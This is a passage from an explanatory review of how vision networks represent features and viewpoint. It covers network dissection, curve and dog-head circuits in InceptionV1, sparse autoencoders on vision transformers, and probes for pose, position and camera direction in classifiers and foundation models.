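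Some units are hard to label cleanly even after this much work. One unit in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues call it a tilted-circle detector and admit that the choice of label is subjective.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a calculation. They used a large set of images in which people had already marked where various concepts appear. For each unit, the procedure marks the parts of every image where the activation exceeds a high threshold, then measures how well these regions coincide with the labelled regions for each concept. The overlap score is the intersection over the union,

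IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the region the unit marks, L is the region people labelled, and both sums run over all the images. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 8,000, and 6,000 pixels belong to both. The union is then 12,000 pixels and the score is 0.5. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept, provided the score is high enough.

Scoring how well units match concepts lets researchers test whether single units are worth studying. If a layer's information were spread evenly across its units, a random weighted sum of units would match concepts as well as a single unit does. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) concluded that single units match concepts significantly better.

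The method can describe units only with a fixed set of labels. Bau and colleagues' labels covered objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. A unit tuned to left-facing objects would get no label or a wrong one, so the method, like a probe, can't identify pose or viewing direction without labels for them.

### Tracing the weights between units

Once researchers know what the units in one layer respond to, they can work out what a later unit computes from the weights that connect them to it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a small group of connected units a circuit. In InceptionV1, each curve unit receives input from simpler curve units in an earlier layer, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights that covers neighbouring positions. The positive weights lie along a curve. At each point on it, simpler units that match the curve's local direction excite the curve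 unit, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, reconstructed the whole algorithm from the weights and built it as an artificial network of their own.

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, but no label records which way a dog is facing. Olah and colleagues nevertheless found a circuit with two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then converge on units that respond to a head facing either way.

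The network works out the head's direction first and then discards it, although it could have reached this tolerance to pose more simply by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Someone who looked only at the final units would conclude that the network ignores pose, but the units just before them represent it explicitly. This account is incomplete because some connections reach the head units without passing through either pathway. In *Zoom In*, the researchers also had not yet tested it by editing the weights.

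Researchers who started from the network also found units they would never have guessed at, such as detectors for borders between fine and coarse texture.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share. Such units are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

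Olah and colleagues found a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars, with windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. A layer of n units has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals. A variable may therefore correspond to a direction across many units, and researchers who examine units one at a time will miss it.

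### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without labels. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of one layer of the first. A typical version, which *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) applied to a vision transformer, has two steps. The encoder turns the layer's activity z into a much longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds the activity from them:

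f = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the layer's activity, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which forces the features to preserve the layer's information. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each image with only a few of them. The constant λ balances the two terms. Researchers hope that a direction useful across many images, but needed in only some of them, corresponds to one meaningful property.

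Halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or reducing the number of active features. *IRIS* (2026) prevents this by resetting each direction to length one after every training step. Another common design, which *SPG* (2026) uses, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the autoencoder to the curve units. No single unit detected curves at certain orientations, and the autoencoder found directions that respond to curves at several of them. It also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This suggests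 the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the features found depend on λ, which the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count.

### Position, depth and camera features in vision transformers

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 32,000 features, with at most eight active per token, and reproduced more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activity across 1.4 million photographs.

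Three features were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Hundreds of others were active only on the registers, which are extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch. These features responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur, and some seemed sensitive to camera effects such as wide-angle distortion.

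To find features related to depth, Fel and colleagues selected the 100 features that contributed most to the output of a linear probe for distance. They then altered the images, such as by blurring away shadows or keeping only sharp edges, and recorded which features changed. The features fell into three groups, which depended on converging lines, on shadows, and on abrupt changes in fine detail. The search relied partly on a prior guess, because the probe needed depth labels. But the labels gave only distances, and the three kinds of cue came from the network. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted one shared set of features to several vision models. It also found features for converging lines, and for the tilt of the image, that were active only in DINOv2.

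Fel and colleagues also describe how labelling features by eye can mislead. For many object classes, one of the most important features is active everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, this feature is active on the grass, so it looks like a background detector. But it disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit, which showed that it depended on the rabbit. Changing a feature can also show that its label is imprecise. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing a feature that looked like "car" removed the cars and a van from a model's labelled map of a street.

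*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) tested how completely an autoencoder captures one variable. The four transformers studied add a learned list of numbers to each of 196 patches to mark its place, but this design does not specify that the patches form rows and columns. Of 3,840 features, about 20 marked rows or columns. Most of these covered a band of one or two rows or columns, and together the bands tiled the image.

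In one of the models, a probe could read a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time. Setting the 20 features to zero cut this to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. But much of the information about position was in the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. When the researchers restored that part, the probe's accuracy rose back to between 57% and 93% across the four models.

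The method did worse on transformers that apply position inside attention at every layer. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in these networks, although probes could still read rows and columns. Passing the activity through the autoencoder alone distorted its spatial structure. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the variable.

### Features that change from run to run

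Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts can produce different features, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows why good reconstruction does not prevent this, using a linear autoencoder with no sparsity penalty. Let the columns of W be perpendicular directions of length one, and let Q be any rotation. The rotated directions WQ give exactly the same reconstruction, because

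(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Suppose the first of two features carries pose and the second carries something else. If the feature axes are rotated by 45°, each feature carries a mixture of the two. A linear probe on the full set of features does equally well before and after the rotation, but a researcher who inspects the features one at a time would find a pose feature only before it.

The sparsity penalty is meant to determine the right rotation, but it does so only partly, since results differ between runs. Fel and colleagues made the features more reproducible by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of activity patterns the network produces. But this constraint alone could make runs agree, so their agreement does not prove that the network uses those directions.

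Researchers can also compare an autoencoder's features with random directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counted features of DINOv2 that closely matched a broad category of objects. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 593 passed the looser of two thresholds, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. So the autoencoder finds structure that chance would not, although only about one in 800 of its features passed this threshold. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, on almost every measure, features from DINOv3, a successor model, matched labelled regions of scenes better than standard clustering and factorisation methods did.

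Continuous variables raise a further difficulty, because the penalty is lower when many features each cover a narrow range of values than when a few features describe the whole range. Suppose a layer represents a mug's angle as cos θ and sin θ. Feature activations cannot be negative, so four features, pointing in the plus and minus directions of each axis, are enough to reconstruct every angle. At 45°, two of them are active at 0.71 each, and the penalty is 1.41λ. A single feature pointing at 45° would reconstruct the same angle with an activation of 1 and a penalty of λ.

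The row and column bands that Mannes and colleagues found look like this kind of tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for tiling and found that a substantial fraction of features in an Inception network have a neighbour pointing in nearly the same direction. Such near-duplicates don't prove tiling, because in one language model the neighbours of a group of tightly packed features were never active. A researcher who examines features one at a time may label one "mug with its handle to the right" without noticing that it belongs to a set encoding the mug's angle. Sorting features by how their activity changes as a rendered object turns would reveal the set, but only to someone who already suspects that the angle matters.

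## Do networks trained only to name things keep track of pose, position and size?

A mug is called a mug whichever way its handle points, so one might expect a network trained only to name objects to lose the handle's direction by the time it produces a name. *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs* (Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2015) describes naming an object and estimating its pose as contradictory tasks, because naming needs a representation that ignores the view, while estimating pose needs one that captures it.

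Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so when an object moves, the activations shift with it. Position information is lost only if later layers merge the responses from different places. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) nevertheless called these networks "position invariant by construction" because their filters are shared. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) started from the opposite hypothesis, that the networks implicitly encode position and that it helps them classify.

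### Splitting a layer's activity into viewpoint and style

In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) measured how much of a layer's activity depends on the view. They rendered nearly 2,900 three-dimensional models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, and ran the images through three convolutional networks. Two of them, AlexNet and VGG, had learned to name objects. The third, Places, had AlexNet's architecture but had learned to name scenes.

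In one experiment they rendered each model from 36 directions around it. They then split the activity of a layer into three parts:

F(s, v) = F_style(s) + F_view(v) + Δ(s, v)

F(s, v) is the layer's activity for model s seen from direction v, minus the average over all images. F_view(v) is the average of F over all models seen from direction v, so it captures what all chairs have in common when they face left, for example. F_style(s) is the average of F over all views of model s, so it captures what is particular to that chair. Δ is what remains after subtracting both averages from F. Because every model appears from every direction, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total, so each part's variance can be expressed as a percentage of the total.

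They repeated this with position and with size in place of direction. The shares below are averages over the three experiments and the five categories, so "viewpoint" includes position and size. The layers are pool5, fc6 and fc7, the last three before the output. Pool5 still keeps a coarse map of the image, while each unit in fc6 and fc7 receives input from the whole layer below.

| Network | Viewpoint (%), pool5 → fc6 → fc7 | Style (%) | Remainder (%) |
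|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4 → 19.4 → 15.6 | 28.2 → 40.3 → 49.4 | 45.0 → 40.3 → 35.0 |
| VGG | 21.2 → 16.4 → 12.3 | 26.4 → 44.3 → 56.2 | 52.4 → 39.3 → 31.5 |
| Places | 26.8 → 21.4 → 17.8 | 26.8 → 39.1 → 49.4 | 46.8 → 39.5 → 32.9 |

The viewpoint share falls by between a third and two fifths, but it is still well above zero in the last layer before the names. It also understates the effect of the view, because if turning a chair reveals an armrest that other chairs lack, the change in activity counts towards the remainder rather than the viewpoint share.

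In a simpler experiment on position, Aubry and Russell moved a small black rectangle around a white background and varied its proportions. In AlexNet, position accounted for 49.8% of the variance in pool5 and still accounted for 33.9% in fc7, two fully connected layers later. The share explained by the rectangle's proportions rose from 9.5% to 37.0% over the same layers.

The decline was smaller with photographs of real objects. On a set of 80 objects, each photographed from 41 viewpoints, the share for rotation in AlexNet fell from 35.4% in pool5 to 29.5% in fc7.

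Aubry and Russell found a steeper decline across layers using a different test. For each of 1,000 photographs of chairs, they found the rendered chair whose activations were most similar. The match had the right orientation to within 20° for 60% of the photographs using pool5, 39% using fc6 and 26% using fc7, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But this method compares whole patterns of activity. As style comes to dominate the pattern, the best match is increasingly a chair of the right design, whichever way it faces. A probe could still recover the orientation by weighting the directions in activation space that carry it.

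They also examined the layout of the viewpoint part with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. In pool5, left-facing and right-facing cars lay close together, while left-facing and right-facing chairs lay far apart. In fc6, the leading components were largely the same for a view and its mirror image, for both chairs and cars, as Freiwald and Tsao found in face patch AL. Smaller components may still separate left from right, so this doesn't show that the layer has lost the distinction.

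### Following one object through the layers

If a camera circles a mug, the images form a closed loop in the space of possible activity patterns, and each layer of the network changes the loop's shape. Bakry and colleagues asked how these loops change from layer to layer. The network could shrink each object's loop to a point, which would make the object's name easy to read out but lose the information about its pose. It could also move the loops apart without collapsing them, so that both name and pose could still be read out.

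One study used AlexNet and videos of household objects on a turntable, filmed from three heights. It left out categories such as balls and apples, which look much the same from all sides. For the test, it held back some of the objects and all the images from the middle height.

The best layer for pose depended on the measure. When the researchers compared the similarities among an object's views with those among points on a perfect circle, the match was best at pool5 and got worse in the fully connected layers. When they predicted pose with kernel ridge regression, a relative of the ridge probe that can also fit non-linear relationships, the fourth convolutional layer did best, with a score of 67.4. By fc6 the score had fallen only to 64.4, while a linear classifier's accuracy in naming the category had risen from 58.6% to 86.7%. The loops shrank most at the last layer, which produces the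 thousand object scores.

The pose scores are based on angular error, which the paper's formula divides by 180°, and are not percentages of correct answers. If the score is one minus that fraction, 64.4 corresponds to an average error of 64°, and guessing would score 50. A layer of AlexNet would then give only a rough estimate of an unfamiliar object's pose. This interpretation may be wrong, because a standard hand-designed description of the image scored 28, well below guessing. How the layers rank is safer evidence than the scores themselves. On ordinary photographs, where each object usually appears only once, regression from the fully connected layers scored between 45 and 50.

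Bakry and colleagues then trained the network further on the turntable images, which show each object from many sides, using only category labels. Afterwards, the final layer held almost no information about viewpoint, but pose had become slightly easier to predict from the earlier layers pool5, fc6 and fc7.

The information that survives in those layers may partly reflect which parts of the object are visible. In *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) ran a video of a mug making two full turns through Inception v3, a network trained on object labels. The activity of many of the 2,048 units in its last hidden layer rose and fell as the mug turned. The researchers ranked the units by how strongly their activity repeated twice per turn, as often as the handle comes into view.

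Silencing the top-ranked units, by setting them to zero, lowered the network's score for "mug" on a separate set of photographs much faster than silencing random units did. It had no special effect on the score for "car". Silencing only the top 20 or so slightly raised the network's confidence in "cup". Most of these units apparently detected the handle, which helps to tell a mug from a cup and whose appearance depends on the angle. But a response that repeats twice per turn cannot distinguish a handle on the left from one on the right, and the analysis rests mainly on one mug.

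### Networks that identify faces

Face-identification networks are a harder test because their task strongly favors ignoring head angle. Two people seen from the front may look more alike than one person seen from the front and from the side. The network turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, and a system compares these lists to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, fitted linear predictors to the features of two networks, using 24,502 images of 500 people. The predictors estimated yaw, the angle by which a head is turned to the side, with an error of about 8° for one network and 9° for the other. They distinguished still photographs from video frames with 87% and 93% accuracy, and level faces from tilted ones with 77% and 72% accuracy, though most of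 the faces were roughly level.

The researchers mirrored every left-facing image before it entered the network, so the yaw result doesn't show whether the network distinguishes left from right. They also split the images at random, so the same people appeared in both the fitting and test sets, and the predictor could have relied partly on how particular people look from the side.

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018) tested a 101-layer network on controlled images of 140 laser-scanned heads, rendered from five angles between 0° and 60° under two kinds of lighting. The network had been trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. Its 512-number code for each image separated the 140 identities almost perfectly. From the same code, linear predictors recovered the lighting with 95% accuracy and the viewpoint with an average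 error of 6.3°. Always answering 30° would have given an average error of 17°, so the code carried a good deal of information about viewpoint, though again the heads turned only one way.

In a two-dimensional map of the code, the images of each person formed a cluster. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, one for each kind of lighting, in which the views formed a chain ordered by angle.

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, tracked yaw across layers and over training. In a 101-layer network, a linear predictor's error was 11.4° at an intermediate convolutional layer, 8.6° at a later one, 11.6° after the final pooling and 11.7° in the final code. The dip in the middle is probably deeper than measured, because the convolutional layers were too large to use whole, and the predictor for the best layer used only 42 of its 2,048 channels.

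During training, the error in predicting yaw from the final code grew from 9.4° after 25,000 steps to 11.3° after 100,000 and 11.7° after 200,000, while information about identity generally increased. Dhar and colleagues also used a small neural network to estimate how much information each layer held about yaw, sex and age. The final code held the least about yaw, and that information had declined fastest during training. So learning to identify people removes yaw from the code, but slowly and incompletely. It is hard to say how much remains, because the paper gives no error for a predictor that always guesses the average angle.

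### How one code can serve both purposes

These results are less paradoxical than they look, because a network can ignore a variable without erasing it, if its code is factorized in Lindsey and Issa's sense. Two units are enough to show how this works for faces. In this invented example, they respond to two people, each seen from the front and turned by 60°:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 | 0.8 × unit 1 − 0.6 × unit 2 |
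|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, front | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Anna, turned | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben, front | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben, turned | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The outputs of both units change when the head turns. No single cutoff on unit 1 separates the two people, since it outputs 6 for Anna from the front and 7 for Ben turned. Unit 2 separates them only narrowly, with 5 for Anna turned and 4 for Ben from the front. The first weighted sum is 10 for Anna and 5 for Ben at either angle. The second is 0 for a frontal face and 5 for a turned one, whoever it is. A final layer that uses the first sum will name both people correctly at either angle, and a probe can still read the angle from the second sum. In this example, the angle accounts for half the variance in the probed layer without making naming less accurate.

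Large networks can represent an object's pose, position and size without affecting how they name it. AlexNet computes its 1,000 object scores as weighted sums of the 4,096 activations in fc7, its last hidden layer. These sums depend on at most 1,000 perpendicular directions, so the activations can change along at least 3,096 others without affecting any score. Differences in pose can lie along those directions, and training on object labels doesn't require the layer to remove them.

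Face networks have less spare capacity. Hill and colleagues' network had to separate 58,020 people with 512 numbers, so changing those numbers in almost any direction would alter somebody's score. They found that a change in head angle made two images of the same person slightly less similar, though identity mattered far more. This limited capacity may be one reason why information about yaw faded as Dhar and colleagues' network trained.

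Real codes are also less regular than the example, in which Anna's and Ben's codes shift by exactly the same amount when they turn. Aubry and Russell's remainder would be zero for such a code, but in AlexNet's fc7 it was 35%. Parde and colleagues found that, in one of their face networks, up to 55% of the 320 numbers in the code differed reliably between frontal and profile images for some people, while nearly all stayed the same for George W. Bush. (Their statistical test detects more differences for people with more photographs, which may explain part of the contrast.) A single linear probe that works across many people or objects picks up only the part of the viewpoint signal that they share.

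### Have newer classifiers been tested?

Most of this evidence comes from AlexNet and its relatives, and from face networks of the late 2010s. There is less evidence from label-trained classifiers studied since then. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, examined how one such classifier handles changes in size. ResNet18 is an older convolutional design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Longon found that, in some channels, the input responded to a small version of a pattern, such as a spotted texture, the block's own output responded to a larger version, and their sum responded to both.

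About 18% of the channels in two of the blocks behaved this way. When Longon held those channels at their average values, accuracy on enlarged photographs fell slightly more than it did with random channels, relative to the effect on photographs of normal size. Longon identified the channels using only synthesised images.

This resembles the circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1, where separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads converge on units that respond to both. In each case, units that distinguish values of the variable feed into units that do not. But Longon did not test whether a probe could still recover size from the later layers, where other channels may preserve it. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) reanalysed earlier recordings from macaque visual cortex and again found that size and position become easier to decode at later stages.

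The best evidence on how pose information changes from layer to layer therefore comes from convolutional networks that few people would now choose, and the pattern may differ in a vision transformer trained on labels. Ding's measurements of viewing direction are much more recent, but they are of models that learned from captions, hidden patches or noisy images rather than from object names.

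## Do today's general-purpose vision models encode where the camera is?

Engineers now build many vision systems on a general-purpose model, a large network that they reuse for many tasks. It learns from captions, hidden image patches or unlabelled photographs. Naming objects plays little part in its training, and no part of the objective requires it to predict where the camera was.

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) introduced Probe3D, an early standard for testing what such models encode about three-dimensional space. They probed ten networks for the depth of each pixel and the direction each visible surface faced. They used a non-linear probe that read several layers at once, because they saw no reason why a network should store 3D properties linearly or in a single layer. The probe could recover both properties from most of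 the models. DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, did best, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came a close second. Probes on CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, produced blurred depth maps that mostly reflected rules of thumb, such as that the floor is near.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) later reported in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* that depth gets easier to decode towards the last layers of DINOv3. However, they fitted a separate regression to each image and describe no test on held-out patches.

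El Banani and colleagues also matched each patch in one photograph to the most similar patch in another photograph of the same object or room, without using a probe. The matches were accurate when the camera had moved a little between the two photographs but poor when it had moved far.

Changing the viewpoint lowers scores less when the task is easier. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) stored labelled patches from photographs of objects such as sofas and toy cows. They then labelled patches in views from other angles by copying from the 30 most similar stored patches. With stored views 15° away, DINOv3's labels overlapped the true outlines with a score of 0.81. With a single stored view, up to 90° away, the score was 0.77. TIPS, the weakest of the seven models in that condition, fell from 0.67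 to 0.46. For all seven, scores dropped most over the first small turns of the camera. Copying the label "sofa" requires only a patch from some part of a sofa, whereas El Banani and colleagues' matching required the same point on it.

Success at matching or copying labels doesn't show that a network encodes where the camera is, because a network whose response to each point on a sofa was the same from every view would do both perfectly. Poor matching doesn't show it either, because the responses could change with the view without any regular relation to the viewing direction.

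### Two spheres at fixed pixels

Ding tested directly whether models encode where the camera is. Each rendered scene contains a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor under a fixed lamp. The spheres' centres stay at the same two pixels as the camera moves, so only perspective, shading, shadows and the look of the floor reveal the viewing direction α. This angle is 0 when the camera looks at right angles to the line between the spheres.

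From each of eight frozen models, Ding took the average activity *a* of the tokens in a small square inside the red sphere, and the average *b* for the blue one. Ding then fitted the shared-plane equation introduced earlier to the difference between them:

h̃(α) ≈ W u(α), with h = a − b and u(α) = (cos α, sin α)

As before, the tilde marks activity minus its average over a camera path, and the same W must work for every scene. In a separate test, a linear readout decoded α from a single image. The table gives its average error for camera positions inside and outside the range used for fitting.

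| Model | What it learned to do | Shared plane, held-out R² | Error inside range | Error outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | generate pictures from text | 0.71 | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | generate pictures from text | 0.87 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | generate pictures of a given class | 0.68 | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | generate pictures from text | 0.52 | 2.1° | 7.7° |
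| DINOv2 | give matching outputs for altered copies of a picture | 0.69 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 0.53 | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | match pictures with captions | 0.54 | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | match pictures with captions | 0.41 | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Predictor using measured outlines and shadows | – | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Seven of the eight models stayed accurate outside the range, but the predictor based on measured geometry did not. The networks' activity therefore contains more information than these few measurements, in a form that lets a linear map generalize to new camera positions.

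Every model had a shared plane, but the plane's strength poorly predicts how well the readout works. Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane and the worst readout outside the range. Ding chose the layers for the two tests separately, so they may describe different stages of the same network. The R² also applies only to activity that changes along a camera path. In PixArt-α, the plane accounts for 71% of that variance, but 14% when the differences between scenes are included.

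In PixArt-α, the direction information lies mostly in the difference between the two spheres' representations. A plane fitted to one sphere's activity alone explained only 5% of its variance. Ding did the subtraction, not the network, though a later layer could compute the same difference with a weighted sum. The plane in the difference appears abruptly, with R² rising from 0.42 after block 5 to 0.71 after block 6, before attention passes much information between the two spheres' tokens.

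MAE and CLIP gave poor depth maps in El Banani and colleagues' test, but their readouts are among the accurate ones in Ding's. Ding used larger versions of both models, and the tasks are also very different. A depth map needs a value for every pixel of a cluttered photograph, while Ding's readout needs only one angle in a very simple scene.

Readouts fitted to the models' inputs had errors of 11° to 40° inside the range. Readouts fitted to the models themselves did better, but part of that improvement could come from their architecture rather than their training, because Ding did not compare the models with untrained copies.

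Even a plane shared by all scenes does not prove that the network computes an angle. Ding points out that image cues that change with the camera in the same way in every scene would also produce such a plane.

### Other shapes and real objects

Ding rendered the same camera paths again, changing one thing at a time. In PixArt-α, changing the lamp or the floor barely moved the plane. Changing the colours rotated it more, but the plane fitted to red and blue spheres still explained the new activity as well as a plane fitted to that activity directly. When cylinders or cubes replaced the spheres, the plane was weaker and partly overlapped with the spheres' plane.

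The readouts held up less well than the plane outside the fitted range, where their error for cylinders rose to 68° in PixArt-α and 55° in DINOv2. The visible top of a cylinder helps to indicate the viewing direction, but it also changes with the camera's height, and every camera outside the range was at an unfamiliar height for its direction. A readout that relied on such a cue would therefore be wrong there even if the plane remained.

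The last set of scenes used scanned household objects, a different pair in each scene, with realistic lighting and textured floors. No model had a shared plane that fit well across these scenes. The best held-out R² was 0.14, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the other six models scored 0.08 or less. Each pair of objects did have its own plane, which in PixArt-α explained about a quarter of the variance on a camera path not used to fit it.

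Reading the direction from single images of these objects still worked in some models. Outside the range, a linear readout shared across scenes had an average error of 14° in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 20° in MAE, compared with 42° for the predictor based on measured geometry. In PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3, the error was about 100°, which is worse than guessing. Averaging tokens over a wider square reduced DINOv2's error from 48° to 28°.

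The neat shared plane therefore appears only with simple rendered shapes. With real objects, one linear readout can still recover the viewing direction from some networks, but that signal accounts for little of the change in their activity as the camera moves.

### Editing the plane

Ding also edited the plane inside PixArt-α to test whether anything depended on it. The first edit removed the plane at block 6 by setting the sphere tokens' coordinates in it to their average. Readouts fitted to the unedited network then had an error of 37° at the next block and 13° at the last block, up from 7° at both. Removing six other directions, which carried slightly more variance, raised the error at the next block only to 9°, although it changed the network's output almost four times as much. Later blocks evidently receive much of their direction information through this plane.

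In the second edit, Ding tried to replace the direction by shifting the sphere tokens to where the plane encodes the opposite viewing direction. At the next block, the decoded angles were about 90° from both the old direction and the new one. In later blocks they drifted back towards the old one, with an error of 29° at the last block, so the network must have other sources for the direction.

PixArt-α generates pictures, so Ding could also test whether the plane controls its output. Ding ran the noise removal backwards from an existing render and then regenerated the picture, holding the plane at a new direction in blocks 2 to 12 throughout. Without any edit, eight of sixteen renders survived this round trip and could be used for the test. Ding requested turns of 90° and 180°, but the view moved by at most 7°. The edits instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

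Another method altered the picture while it was being generated until a readout gave the requested direction. The readout could end up within 10° of its target, but the spheres had only changed colour. Their sizes, their shadows and the perspective of the floor did not change. The readout uses only the spheres, which fill 5% of the picture but received 42% of the correction. Recolouring them was apparently an easier way to bring the readout to its target than moving the camera.

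These failures are evidence that the plane can't be used to control the camera. It might still be possible to control the camera elsewhere in PixArt-α, since both methods worked through the spheres' tokens and most of the evidence about perspective is in the floor and background.

### From one view to the next in real rooms

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that a being that never moved could not have acquired the concept of space. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also holds for vision models, which only receive pictures that somebody else took. Using videos of rooms in which only the camera moves, they tested whether the difference between a network's activity for two frames (zₜ for frame t) reveals how the camera moved between them.

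A camera movement takes six numbers, three for the distance travelled along each axis and three for the rotation. (SE(3), in the title, is the mathematicians' name for the set of all such movements.) Chen and colleagues express the movement ΔP from the camera's own position, as in "one metre forward" rather than "one metre north", so that the same movement gets the same numbers anywhere in the room. The simplest hypothesis is

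ΔP ≈ W(zₜ₊ₛ − zₜ)

where s is the number of frames between the two views and W is the same matrix for every starting point.

The hypothesis failed. For DINOv2, the held-out R² was −0.28, which is worse than always guessing the average movement. The best of 18 representations, from the video model V-JEPA 2.1, scored only 0.09, even though Chen and colleagues picked the layer with the highest test score for each. They conclude that the activity is curved, so the same movement changes it differently from different starting points. Overfitting may explain some of the failure, because they used one fixed regression penalty and many rooms have only a few hundred frames.

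They then put a small network φ, which they call a Poincaré adapter, in front of the linear map:

ΔP ≈ W(φ(zₜ₊ₛ) − φ(zₜ))

The adapter reduces each frame's activity to 20 numbers. It processes the two frames separately, so the only comparison between them is the subtraction. With the adapter, DINOv2 reached an R² of about 0.65, averaged over three rooms. When Chen and colleagues subtracted first and applied φ to the difference, R² fell from 0.61 to 0.48 in a matched comparison. A network trained to give the camera's absolute position and orientation failed, with an R² of −1.75.

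The non-linear adapter probably isn't computing the camera pose by itself, because the same kind of adapter scored below zero on raw pixels and on a DINOv2 with random weights. Chen and colleagues found further evidence using a measure that requires no fitting. For each frame, they compared the ten frames with the most similar activity to the ten with the nearest camera poses. The overlap was about 0.38 for DINOv2, close to that of networks trained to reconstruct 3D geometry, and 0.11 for random weights.

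The three rooms that average 0.65 are far from typical. Chen and colleagues trained separate adapters for 707 rooms of the same collection. With DINOv2, R² was above zero in 31% of them and above 0.3 in 3%, and the best room reached 0.67. The three rooms may have scored higher partly because their adapter was better tuned.

The rates were also low for DUSt3R, which learned to reconstruct geometry (37% and 6%). Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the videos, because the success rate was 81% in rooms with more than 1,000 pairs of frames. In a smaller collection with dense recordings and more accurate camera poses, DINOv2 scored above zero in eight of ten rooms and above 0.3 in five. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the headline figure describes only favourable rooms.

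Most of these tests also train and test the adapter in the same room, using the first 80% of a video for training and the rest for testing. When Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on several rooms and tested it on 31 new ones, the share of new rooms with an R² above zero rose from about 18% with five training rooms to 50% with 200. The share was still rising, so more training rooms might help further.

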